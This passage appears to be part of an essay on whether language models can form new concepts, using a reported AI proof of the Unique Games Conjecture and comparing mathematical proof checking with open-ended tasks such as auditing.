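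Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. The release included a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof's construction is completely new. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models can't form new ideas. The proof also had to use the construction after introducing it, so if the system's weights stayed fixed while it worked, it must have reasoned successfully with something that wasn't in its training data.

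A defender of Byrnes could reply that one new construction, made from familiar mathematical parts, is much less than a new field with dozens of interdependent concepts. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a considerably weaker claim than "models can't invent concepts". The construction is weaker evidence against Zahavy's argument, because a mathematician starts from agreed premises and Zahavy was mainly concerned with where new premises come from.

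We can learn much less about imitation from the proof. Since 2024, OpenAI has trained its reasoning models both to predict human text and, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems for reward. Unless the system behind the proof was an exception, we can't say how much of its ability came from copying people. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a model of similar size trained only to imitate people.

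Mathematics also provides a check that an audit lacks. Byrnes made this point about an earlier system that used a proof checker to test its attempts. A model looking for a proof can try thousands of strange ideas and keep the one that passes. A model studying the company's invoices has no comparable way to check whether a month of study has left it with the auditor's idea of what is suspicious.
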